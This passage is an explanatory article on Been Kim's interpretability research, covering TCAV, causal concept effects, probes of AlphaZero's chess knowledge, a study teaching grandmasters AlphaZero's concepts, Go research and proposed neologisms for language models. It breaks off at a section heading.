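# Been Kim on explaining neural networks through concepts and on learning from AI

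## Finding human concepts inside a network: TCAV and AlphaZero's chess knowledge

Been Kim is a computer scientist who works on interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to help people understand how models work. She received her doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015, with a thesis on interactive and interpretable models for collaboration between people and machines. She then worked at Google Brain and is now a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. She is best known for TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method that measures how often a human concept such as "striped" pushes a network towards a given answer. She later co-wrote studies of the chess system AlphaZero and a proposal to add new words to language models so that people can talk with them more precisely.

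On her web page Kim writes that people and machines should communicate in high-level, human-friendly concepts, so that everyone can follow, however little they know about machine learning. She explained why in a 2019 interview with Quanta Magazine, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*. People describe a photograph as a dog with puffy hair, not by the colour values of pixels 100 to 200. A doctor who uses a model to diagnose cancer wants to know whether the model responds to "fused glands", a feature doctors look for in cell specimens, or to a bluish tint that happens to appear in some images. Kim distinguished this aim from studying networks scientifically for its own sake. Users need to understand a tool well enough to use it safely, much as a chainsaw owner needs the warnings in the manual, and a good explanation should also reveal when the tool is unsafe.

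### Concepts as directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called an activation. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, a longer list marks a point in a space with more dimensions (16,384 per layer in AlphaZero's network). If pictures of striped things land in one region of that space and other pictures land elsewhere, the direction from "not striped" to "striped" is called a concept vector. Researchers find it with a linear probe, a simple model that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict a property of the input.

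Kim describes the wider project with two sets: H, for what humans can represent, and M, for what machines can represent. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used an early form of this idea in the TCAV paper, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where they treated an interpretation as a function from the model's space to the space of human concepts. They expected any such function to miss part of the model's state and some human concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that chess gives a well-defined estimate of H, because players have built up its theory over a long time. In both TCAV and the first AlphaZero study, a researcher starts from H by naming a concept that people already have, then looks for it in M.

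### How TCAV works

To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things (30 pictures sufficed for one of the paper's concepts) and a batch of random pictures. The concept does not have to be one of the network's own categories, and the pictures do not have to come from its training data. The user runs both batches through the network, records the activations at one layer and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The concept vector *v* has length one, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the striped side.

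Up to this point the method is an ordinary probe, and it shows only that stripes are readable from the layer. The next step examines the network's answer. Call the activation of input *x* at layer *l* *f*(*x*), and let *h* be the function by which the remaining layers turn that activation into a raw score for class *k*, here "zebra". The gradient of *h* lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation. Its dot product with *v* gives the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves slightly in the striped direction:

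$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

The user repeats this for every zebra picture in the collection. The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which the result is positive:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of zebra pictures with } S > 0}{\text{number of all zebra pictures}}$$

Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), and four zebra pictures have the gradients (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (0, 1). The dot products are 0.6, 0.7, −0.2 and 0.8. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the three positive products were a thousand times smaller, because the score depends only on the signs of the products. Kim and colleagues noted that a different measure could take size into account.

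Any batch of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces some vector and therefore some score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues trained the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures. They ran a two-sided t-test on the scores and kept the concept only if the scores differed significantly from 0.5, with a correction for testing more than one hypothesis. The concept "dotted" scored high for zebras in one layer of an image classifier but failed the test. With 500 runs, an average only slightly different from 0.5 can pass, so a significant score doesn't necessarily mean a large influence.

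### Testing the score against a known answer

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. The concept "red" scored high for fire engines, "arms" for dumbbells, and "female" for aprons, although nobody had trained the networks on gender categories. These results are plausible, but that is only weak evidence that they are correct when no one knows what the networks rely on.

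To test whether TCAV scores reflect what a network relies on, the researchers took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption into each one and trained four networks, each with a different chance that the caption was wrong. At zero noise every cab carried the word "cab", while at 30% noise a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the caption in three pictures out of ten. A network could solve the task from the picture, the caption or both. The researchers then removed the captions and measured accuracy again, reasoning that a network relying on the picture would still do well. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV scored the picture concept above the caption concept. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. This is the paper's best evidence that TCAV scores reflect what a network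 relies on, though the reported comparison covers only two classes and accuracy without captions is only an approximate measure of reliance on the picture.

Kim and her colleagues used the same networks to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels said to matter most for a prediction. Fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at pictures with their maps, made by two different methods, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment counts against saliency maps, but because participants did not see TCAV scores, it does not establish that people would draw better conclusions from TCAV. Other failures of saliency maps became a recurring theme of Kim's work.

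In the medical case, a model graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can destroy sight, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 to 4. For level 4, the most severe, concepts that doctors use for that diagnosis scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For level 1, a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2 also scored high. The model often misgraded level 1 patients as level 2, and the score suggested a possible reason. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1. This is a useful lead, but it comes from one model and one expert. Kim and colleagues suggested that TCAV might help experts fix such errors, but did not report a repaired model.

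### Correlation, cause and the choice of examples

TCAV's gradient step adds to what a probe can show by measuring how the output responds to movement along the concept vector. But the vector may represent more than the intended concept. Kim studied this problem with Goyal, Feder and colleagues in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019). They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with red and green bars in both classes. In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar left its answer unchanged. Yet colour's TCAV score was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues attributed this to the correlation between colour and class. If most green examples are also vertical, a vector that separates green from red will tend to point partly towards "vertical"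 as well, and the gradient along it will be positive even though the network ignores colour.

Their alternative, CaCE, is the average change in the classifier's output when someone adds the concept to an image and leaves everything else as it was:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

The *do* marks an intervention. It means making the bar green, whereas ordinary conditional probability would mean looking at the bars that happen to be green. The researchers could make that change exactly in artificial images. For ordinary photographs, they trained a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, to produce pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. The table compares the exact effect with the generator's estimate and with TCAV. It covers the bar images and photographs of bathrooms and showers into which the researchers had pasted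 an object.

| Images | Share with the concept in each class | Exact effect | Generator's estimate | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars (colour) | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Bars (colour) | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Rooms (pasted object) | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Rooms (pasted object) | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The TCAV column gives a share of inputs, while the other columns give a change in output, so a score of 0.76 does not mean an effect of 0.76. Even so, by TCAV's own standard a concept with no effect should score around 0.5, and here a mild imbalance in the data raised the score well above that.

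CaCE requires concepts that can be changed one at a time, which is impossible when two of them exclude each other. The generator learns from the same imbalanced data as the classifier, so it may add a car when asked for a bicycle. A second way of using the generator, which starts from real images, estimated the effect in the 99-to-1 bars case at 0.30 when the true figure was 0.58. CaCE also treats the classifier as a black box, so it can show that a concept in the picture changes the answer, but not where in the network that concept is represented.

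Another objection is that a concept vector can absorb anything its example pictures share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, presumably because the executives in the example photographs wore suits. Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), cite several later studies that found concept-based explanations inconsistent, highly variable or sensitive to the dataset that defines the concept. TCAV's significance test does little to catch a skewed set of examples, because it redraws the random pictures 500 times but uses the same concept pictures each time. A skewed set can therefore give a stable score and pass.

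### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a harder test of whether networks learn human concepts than an image classifier, where such concepts are unsurprising because people chose the photographs and categories. DeepMind's system became stronger than the best human players by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. Its neural network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an expected result for the game. A search procedure uses the network to look ahead. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied the network without the search. Kim and Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, were co-authors.

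They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More elaborate ones came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose authors had written formulas for material, mobility, king safety and threats, and the team coded 116 more. They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games, calculated every concept for each position and recorded AlphaZero's activations. Then they trained a separate probe for each concept, at each of the network's 20 layers, on copies of the network saved at different points in a training run of a million steps. Each probe's weights *w* minimise

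$$L\big(g_w(z_d),\, c(z_0)\big) + \lambda \lvert w \rvert$$

where *c*(*z*₀) is the true value of the concept in position *z*₀, *g* is the probe's prediction from the activation *z* at layer *d*, and *L* is the squared error. The second term penalises weights, which forces the probe to make do with a small part of the activation and keeps it from working out the concept on its own. For numerical concepts the score is *r*², the share of the variation that the probe predicts in 30,000 positions it has not seen: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

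For many concepts, scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose steeply through roughly the first ten layers and then levelled off. From 64,000 steps onwards, *r*² for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position passed 0.75 after ten layers. The network also encoded whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which amounts to looking ahead slightly. In the 12 cases where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's rating of White's position, Black's queen was open to capture. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to anticipate such exchanges, whereas Stockfish handles them in its search.

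To see how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, the team tried to predict the network's expected result from the concept values alone. Material and space were the first concepts to contribute to the prediction, at 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps, and their contribution grew substantially from 32,000. After 128,000 steps, the implied values of the pieces settled near the ones that beginners learn. AlphaZero learned standard openings rapidly between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, when the combined probability of four classical replies to 1. e4 rose from 20% to 80%.

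AlphaZero's openings developed differently from human play. It began with all first moves equally likely and narrowed them down, whereas human players in recorded games began with an overwhelming preference for 1. e4 and broadened their choices over five centuries. Separate training runs of AlphaZero also settled on different main replies to the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening.

The probes could hardly find some concepts. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the longer preprint, reports that the weak results disproportionately involved pawns, for instance the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. This may reflect the method more than the network, since a board usually holds more pawns than other pieces and the penalty on the probes' weights disadvantages concepts that depend on many squares. Scores for threats and for material differences rose in the early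 layers of the trained network and then dropped. The network may discard that information after using it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read, so a low score is poor evidence that a concept is absent.

Before he saw the other results, Kramnik examined matches between copies of AlphaZero from four stages of training, with 100 games per pairing. The copy from 32,000 steps won every game against the one from 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to the earlier copy's crude grasp of what pieces are worth. The copy from 64,000 steps beat the 32,000 copy 79 times and lost once, and he saw the main difference in king safety. The copy from 128,000 steps won 52 games against the 64,000 copy and lost 8, and he judged it much better at telling which attacks would succeed. The regressions had shown these skills emerging in roughly the same order. Kramnik also thought that tactical skill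 came before positional skill, but the support for that is thin. The 64,000 copy's advantage over its predecessor was 365 points on the Elo rating scale when the team started games from tactical openings, and 343 when they started from positional ones.

### Readable, learned and used

A probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues named their paper after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They trained probes to read whether a film review was positive or negative from the activations of the language model BERT, and did the same on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the real model, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. When the probes read parts of speech instead,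 only the middle layers were distinguishable. Much of the information was already in the words, and it survives a pass through random layers. This matters in practice because developers now read activations for safety purposes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes growing urgency at Anthropic about deploying monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

The AlphaZero study holds up well against this objection. Its plots include the untrained network at step zero and the raw board at layer zero, and for many concepts the scores at both are low. The plots also show when a probe can predict a concept directly from the board, as with simple piece counts. TCAV lacks this safeguard because its significance test resamples images and never randomises the network.

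Determining whether AlphaZero uses the concepts is harder. McGrath and colleagues concede that a probe may have found something that merely accompanies the human concept, and that a high score is only a proxy. They used TCAV's concept vector without its gradient step, and predicting the expected result from concept values again shows only a correlation. The obvious remedy is to change one concept and watch the output, but this is difficult in chess. If a queen is shielding its king from check, for example, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king and changes several other concepts at once. Editing the activations directly avoids that problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position would produce, where its output could be meaningless.

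The probes also leave much of the network unexplained. Most scores level off or fall after the early layers, which suggests that the later layers compute things outside the list of human concepts. McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt to study the later layers without such a list, using a technique that splits activations into recurring patterns, but they could not explain most of the patterns they found there. Some of what remains unexplained may be chess knowledge that people do not yet have, and Schut and colleagues started from that possibility.

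## Teaching grandmasters chess concepts that AlphaZero found

Lisa Schut, then a doctoral student at Oxford, interned at Google DeepMind with Kim as her mentor. She looked for knowledge that a machine represents and people do not, which Kim writes as M minus H. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) proposed that AlphaZero has such knowledge and that people can learn it. A machine may outplay every human because it calculates more, uses familiar ideas in new ways, or has ideas that nobody has thought of. Schut and colleagues counted the last two as superhuman knowledge, but not sheer calculation.

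Schut and colleagues' model case was move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the professional Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board, but Go players learn to play that move only on the third or fourth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalling that players suspected the operator had made a mistake. Silver adds that the move has since become part of Go knowledge. People noticed move 37 because it came up in a famous match. Schut and colleagues wanted to find such ideas systematically, without a person first guessing what to look for.

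The researchers chose top players as pupils because of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's concept of the zone of proximal development. This zone covers what a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help from someone more capable. AlphaZero's ideas may be just inside a world champion's zone but far outside a beginner's. Top players are also used to picking up a pattern from a few examples, so the researchers did not have to put the concepts into words.

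### From a search tree to a concept vector

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. Some concepts are visible in a single moment, such as a car being on a motorway. Others, such as the car accelerating, are visible only over a sequence of moments. The researchers looked for concepts that unfold over a sequence of moves, because chess plans do too.

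They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from varied openings. Then they compared two late versions, 75 Elo points apart, and kept 3,974 positions in which the two chose different moves. The differences between these versions come from what AlphaZero learned late in training, when it already played better than any human.

In each position AlphaZero's search builds a tree of possible continuations. The researchers took the line that AlphaZero chose and set it against lines that its search had rated clearly lower or explored less. They passed the positions in all these lines through the network and recorded the activations. The concept vector *v* is the solution to

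$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

Here *z*⁺ is the activation after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ is the activation at the same depth in a worse line that branches off at move *j*. The method minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, which drives most of them to zero. The result should be a simple direction along which the chosen line always scores at least as high as the worse ones. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

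Suppose the chosen line has the activations (3, 1) and (4, 2) at two successive moves, and a rejected line has (1, 1) and (2, 3). The vector (1, 0) meets both constraints, since 3 is at least 1 and 4 is at least 2. The vector (0, 1) fails the second, since 2 is less than 3. The zero vector (0, 0) also meets both constraints, and no vector is smaller, so the printed problem, taken literally, always has a useless solution. The preprint's appendix on the optimisation includes no minimum margin or fixed length that would exclude it.

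The researchers must have excluded the zero vector in practice, because it would also meet every constraint on new positions. When they tested the method on Stockfish's concepts, the constraints held only 76% of the time at layer 19. Anyone repeating the work has to guess the missing condition, and DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code.

Other tests on known concepts went better. The constraints held in 99% of new cases for the presence of a piece and in 92% for themes from a set of strategy puzzles. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations along the vector for a strategic theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. This is evidence that the network uses these human concepts, which McGrath and colleagues could not establish with probes alone. The evidence does not cover the new concepts.

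### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

Many of the new vectors stood for familiar ideas or fitted only one position. To filter them, the researchers first tested whether another network could learn each concept. For each vector, they collected example positions that met its constraints. The student network was an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of cases. They trained the student on some of the examples to match the final version's move probabilities and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

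Students trained on examples of a concept improved more on that concept than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of concept examples, they reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 100,000 training steps of self-play according to the preprint, or 10,000 to 250,000 according to the published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The concept examples also improved play on random positions more than training on random positions did, so some of their advantage may come from being better lessons in general rather than from the particular concept.

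Both versions report that this stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. They link the figure to the choice of a student with less than 20% agreement, so most concepts were apparently removed because there was no suitable student, rather than because a student tried and failed to learn them.

For the second filter, the researchers gathered activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. From each collection they extracted a set of basic directions, *u*, which can be combined in different amounts to rebuild other vectors. The novelty score compares how far the best attempt with *k* directions from each set misses the concept vector:

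$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AlphaZero}} \Big\rVert^2$$

A positive score means that the vector can be rebuilt better from AlphaZero's games. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Together, the two filters would leave about 17 of 1,000 candidates.

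Schut and colleagues had used a similar comparison to decide where to look. At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games spanned 7,857, although the raw positions spanned almost the same number (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans). The researchers took the difference in activations as a hint of knowledge absent from human games.

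Both measures are weak evidence about what people know, because AlphaZero's own network processes both sets of positions. Even when they show that a vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, a grandmaster may already understand the idea but seldom get to play it.

### The study with four grandmasters

The participants named in the preprint are Vladimir Kramnik (a co-author of the earlier AlphaZero study), Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received three or four concepts, mostly different from the others', with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The puzzles were not labelled by concept.

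In the first phase, the grandmasters had two hours to choose a move in each position and write down their thoughts. In the second, they spent an hour studying the same positions along with AlphaZero's calculations. In the third, they had two hours for new positions based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned positions to the first or third phase. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the written comments revealed faulty reasoning.

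The reported total of 36 to 48 puzzles per person counts the first set twice, because the second phase repeated it. Each grandmaster therefore saw only about 24 to 32 different positions. The preprint gives the scores as percentages, while the published version gives the counts:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 to 42 |
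| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 to 58 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 to 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 to 44 |

The last row has a small discrepancy. Seven out of 15 is 47%, but the preprint's 44% fits seven out of 16. The published table lists 15 but keeps the old gain of six points. In total, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it, so the whole result depends on 11 additional correct answers.

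### A concept learned and a concept missed

On one concept, a grandmaster improved from zero to two correct answers out of four. In the first example, early in the game, the grandmaster brought White's bishop into play on e3, a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, to g5, which invites Black to chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to e3.

This helps White, even though it looks like a waste of moves, because Black's pawn cannot go back and its advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points on players' usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn were on its original square. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players have long used bishops to provoke pawn moves. They think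 the new idea may be to sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage instead of an immediate gain.

In another example of the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to advance a pawn that shields its own king, which players are usually advised not to do. In the final test, the grandmaster found a bishop move that ties a black rook to the defence of a pawn, and another that discourages Black from advancing a pawn. The researchers describe the common idea as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. They acknowledge that the link between the examples is not obvious, which makes it hard to say exactly what the grandmaster learned.

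To help interpret the new concepts, the researchers drew a graph linking them to human concepts that tend to appear in the same positions. The graph links this concept to "space" (control of territory) and "recapture". But it contains 29% of all possible links, so any one link only slightly narrows down the meaning.

Schut and colleagues conclude that one grandmaster did not learn a concept that involves playing for space while behind in material, and may have needed more examples. In the first phase, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance near White's own king, but missed a subtle queen move that follows it. In the third phase, AlphaZero chose to push a pawn at the edge of the board and gradually damage Black's pawn structure. The grandmaster rejected this move because Black could answer with a rook move that tries to hold on to the extra material, but AlphaZero calculated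 that the rook would be badly placed there. A correct answer followed by a wrong one is weak evidence that the player did not learn the concept, just as two correct answers out of four are weak evidence of success.

### How much the improvement can show

The student networks were compared with networks trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had no comparison group. Their scores might have risen after an hour with any AlphaZero puzzles, because they now expected quiet and counterintuitive moves. The published version raises this possibility but argues that elite players, who routinely search for such moves, are less likely to be affected this way than weaker players. Schut (2025), in her doctoral thesis *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, says more directly that the study did not measure improvement on a concept the players had not studied. She adds, correctly, that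 a general habit of looking for engine-like patterns would still be useful to them, but such a habit would not support the claim that people learned particular concepts from M minus H. A study could separate the two explanations by testing each grandmaster on both taught and untaught concepts.

Differences in difficulty between puzzles add more uncertainty. Allocating the puzzles at random prevents anyone from deliberately putting easier ones in the last phase, but with only four puzzles per concept, an uneven split can easily happen by chance.

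Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In the published version, Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because even the most uniform set of changes that fits the published counts gives one of about 0.32. The gain would then be 2.7 standard errors from zero instead of seven. This calculation still treats the 13 concepts as independent, although four people supplied all the answers. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one.

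Matching AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect sign of understanding. In the third phase, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, which counted as a failure. One puzzle was a drawn endgame with several equally good moves, which the researchers list as a shortcoming of their selection method. In another position, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to err. AlphaZero's training assumes an equally strong opponent, so its choice may be correct for AlphaZero but poor advice for a person.

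The written comments are the best evidence that the players understood individual solutions. After seeing the bishop move to g5, the grandmaster explained why the weakened pawn would make Black's planned counterattack less effective and give White a target. It is less clear from the comments whether the ideas were new to the players. They called some "something new" or "not natural", but one player, who had preferred a dramatic sacrifice to AlphaZero's quiet pawn move, judged the pawn move technically strong and still "within [the] human perspective". Explaining a solution after seeing it is easier than applying the idea elsewhere, and the researchers report no later test of whether the players retained what they had learned.

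Schut asks in her thesis whether people learn the machine's concept or develop some other skill that happens to help. She suggests the difference may not matter if the aim is to advance human understanding. It does matter for Kim's broader project, which aims to teach people the machine's own concepts. Schut and colleagues propose letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero so they can find out why their ideas fail.

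### Learning from machines in Go

Professional Go offers far more data, since players have trained with superhuman programs for about a decade. Dharna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues to support the view that AI has changed how experts approach the game. In the same collection, Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing itself, rediscovered the corner sequences that people had refined over centuries and then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals now study and play the new sequences.

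Much of this could be imitation. Schut observes that chess engines have already shifted players' preparation towards finding and memorising the engines' ideas. But the final phase of her chess study used positions that were new to the players, so they could not succeed by recalling a move they had seen.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* that earlier research links exposure to AI with better and more novel moves, but also with convergence on fewer patterns. Better moves don't show whether players understood the AI's ideas or imitated its moves, since copying a strong program also improves play. Widespread copying would produce convergence, but so would players each understanding the same superior idea.

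Their own study measures how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another in professional Go games from 1980 to 2026. The program KataGo predicts who will end up controlling each point. The researchers add a stone at random, record which areas' predictions change together, and combine these dependencies into a single number they call strategic tension. It is high when one move can affect many unsettled areas at once.

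Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Since 2016 it has been close to the tension in games by Leela Zero, a program that learned by self-play. But the rise began well before AlphaGo's victory, and a historical trend cannot isolate the effect of AI. Games of random moves have even higher tension for most of their length, so high tension is not a measure of skill.

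The study offers some evidence against simple copying. Modern professionals have not moved towards the spatial habits of the tournament engines in the comparison, which play farther from the previous move and closer to the edge. Instead, players seem to have changed how they coordinate the whole board. But a player can also reach a complicated position by following a memorised opening, without understanding what comes next. In balanced positions, human error rates still climb through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulate, while the tournament engines seem to keep theirs low.

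## Inventing words for talking with language models

Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts through examples, without naming them. A language model can answer questions in ordinary words, so people could try to name its concepts and discuss them with it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this will require new words, or neologisms. A neologism can name a human concept that people want to teach a machine, or a machine concept that people want to learn.

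### Why familiar words may mislead

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. They expect differences even where H and M seem to overlap, for instance between a person's idea of high-quality code and a model's. They illustrate the premise with move 37 and the grandmaster study but do not otherwise defend it.

If a machine's concepts differ from ours, a familiar word can hide the difference. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment*ₘ* to remind readers that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways that nobody has examined. The caution is reasonable, since TCAV's "CEO" vector turned out to be associated with pinstripes, but the new label is a weak reminder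 because it still contains the word "sentiment".

A useful word also needs the right amount of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, because nobody could reuse it, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues compare the overly specific word to a complete account of a network's circuits, and the overly general one to testing only its inputs and outputs. Successful new words such as "doomscroll" fall between these extremes. They also combine with other words, so a person who knew what a model meant by good*ₘ* could ask for answers that are both short and good*ₘ*.

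### Four objections

Some researchers expect the gap to close by itself as models grow, since language models have already progressed from barely coherent paragraphs to poems and working code. Hewitt and colleagues reply that one meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically, and that superhuman systems will widen the gap. The second point is stronger, because making a model imitate people more closely cannot remove the knowledge it has that people lack. But this doesn't show that new words are the remedy, since a more capable model might also explain itself better in plain English.

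Others think existing words are enough because people can always combine them to describe a new idea. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may exist for any concept, but say it may be too long to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". With this reply, Hewitt and colleagues give up much of the claim in the paper's title. Experiments can still test the narrower claim that new words are more convenient and easier to reuse than descriptions.

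A third group of objectors wants an exhaustive map of a network's features and circuits. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such maps can keep up with growing models, and point out that biologists mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* without coming to understand the animal. A wiring diagram alone may not be enough, but the comparison is weaker against the map these objectors want, which would also give each part's function. Researchers can also inspect and alter a network far more easily than a worm.

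The last objection is that abstraction only loses information, so an exact mechanistic account is the standard to aim for. Hewitt and colleagues ask whether an exact account would stop at layers, single units, the code, the silicon or its atoms. They add that such accounts look for human concepts in machines and give people no way to communicate back to them. Their first point is right, but it only rules out the extreme view that an explanation should use no abstraction. Researchers who study circuits have already chosen a level of abstraction, and the argument does not show that words provide a better one.

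### How a model learns a new word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. To add a neologism, Hewitt and colleagues create one new token *w* and copy the embedding of an existing word as a starting point. They put the token into ordinary prompts and pair each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training then changes only the new embedding and leaves the rest of the model frozen:

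$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt containing the new word, *y_c* is the preferred answer, *y_r* is the rejected one, and *D* is the collection of examples. The preferred answers show what a person wants when the goal is to teach the model a human concept. For a machine concept, the pairs of answers contrast two kinds of behaviour that people want to understand. If a prompt doesn't contain the new word, the model behaves exactly as the original did.

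The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log (R_c / R_r)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta \log R_c\big)$$

*R_c* is the model's current probability for the preferred answer divided by its probability before training, and *R_r* is the same ratio for the rejected answer. Both equal 1 at the start. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.2. (The paper writes the probabilities out in full and has a plus sign where this version requires a minus, apparently a misprint, since the text describes a comparison with the starting model.)

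The first part falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was at the start. Used alone, it would fall even if both answers became less likely, as long as the rejected one dropped further, and in early trials this produced garbled text. The second part therefore rewards making the preferred answer more likely. If the preferred answer doubles in probability and the rejected one falls to a quarter of its starting probability, the total loss drops from 1.39 to 1.13. If the preferred answer halves and the rejected one falls to a sixteenth, the ratio between them also grows eightfold, but the loss drops only to 1.27.

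### Length, variety and "good"

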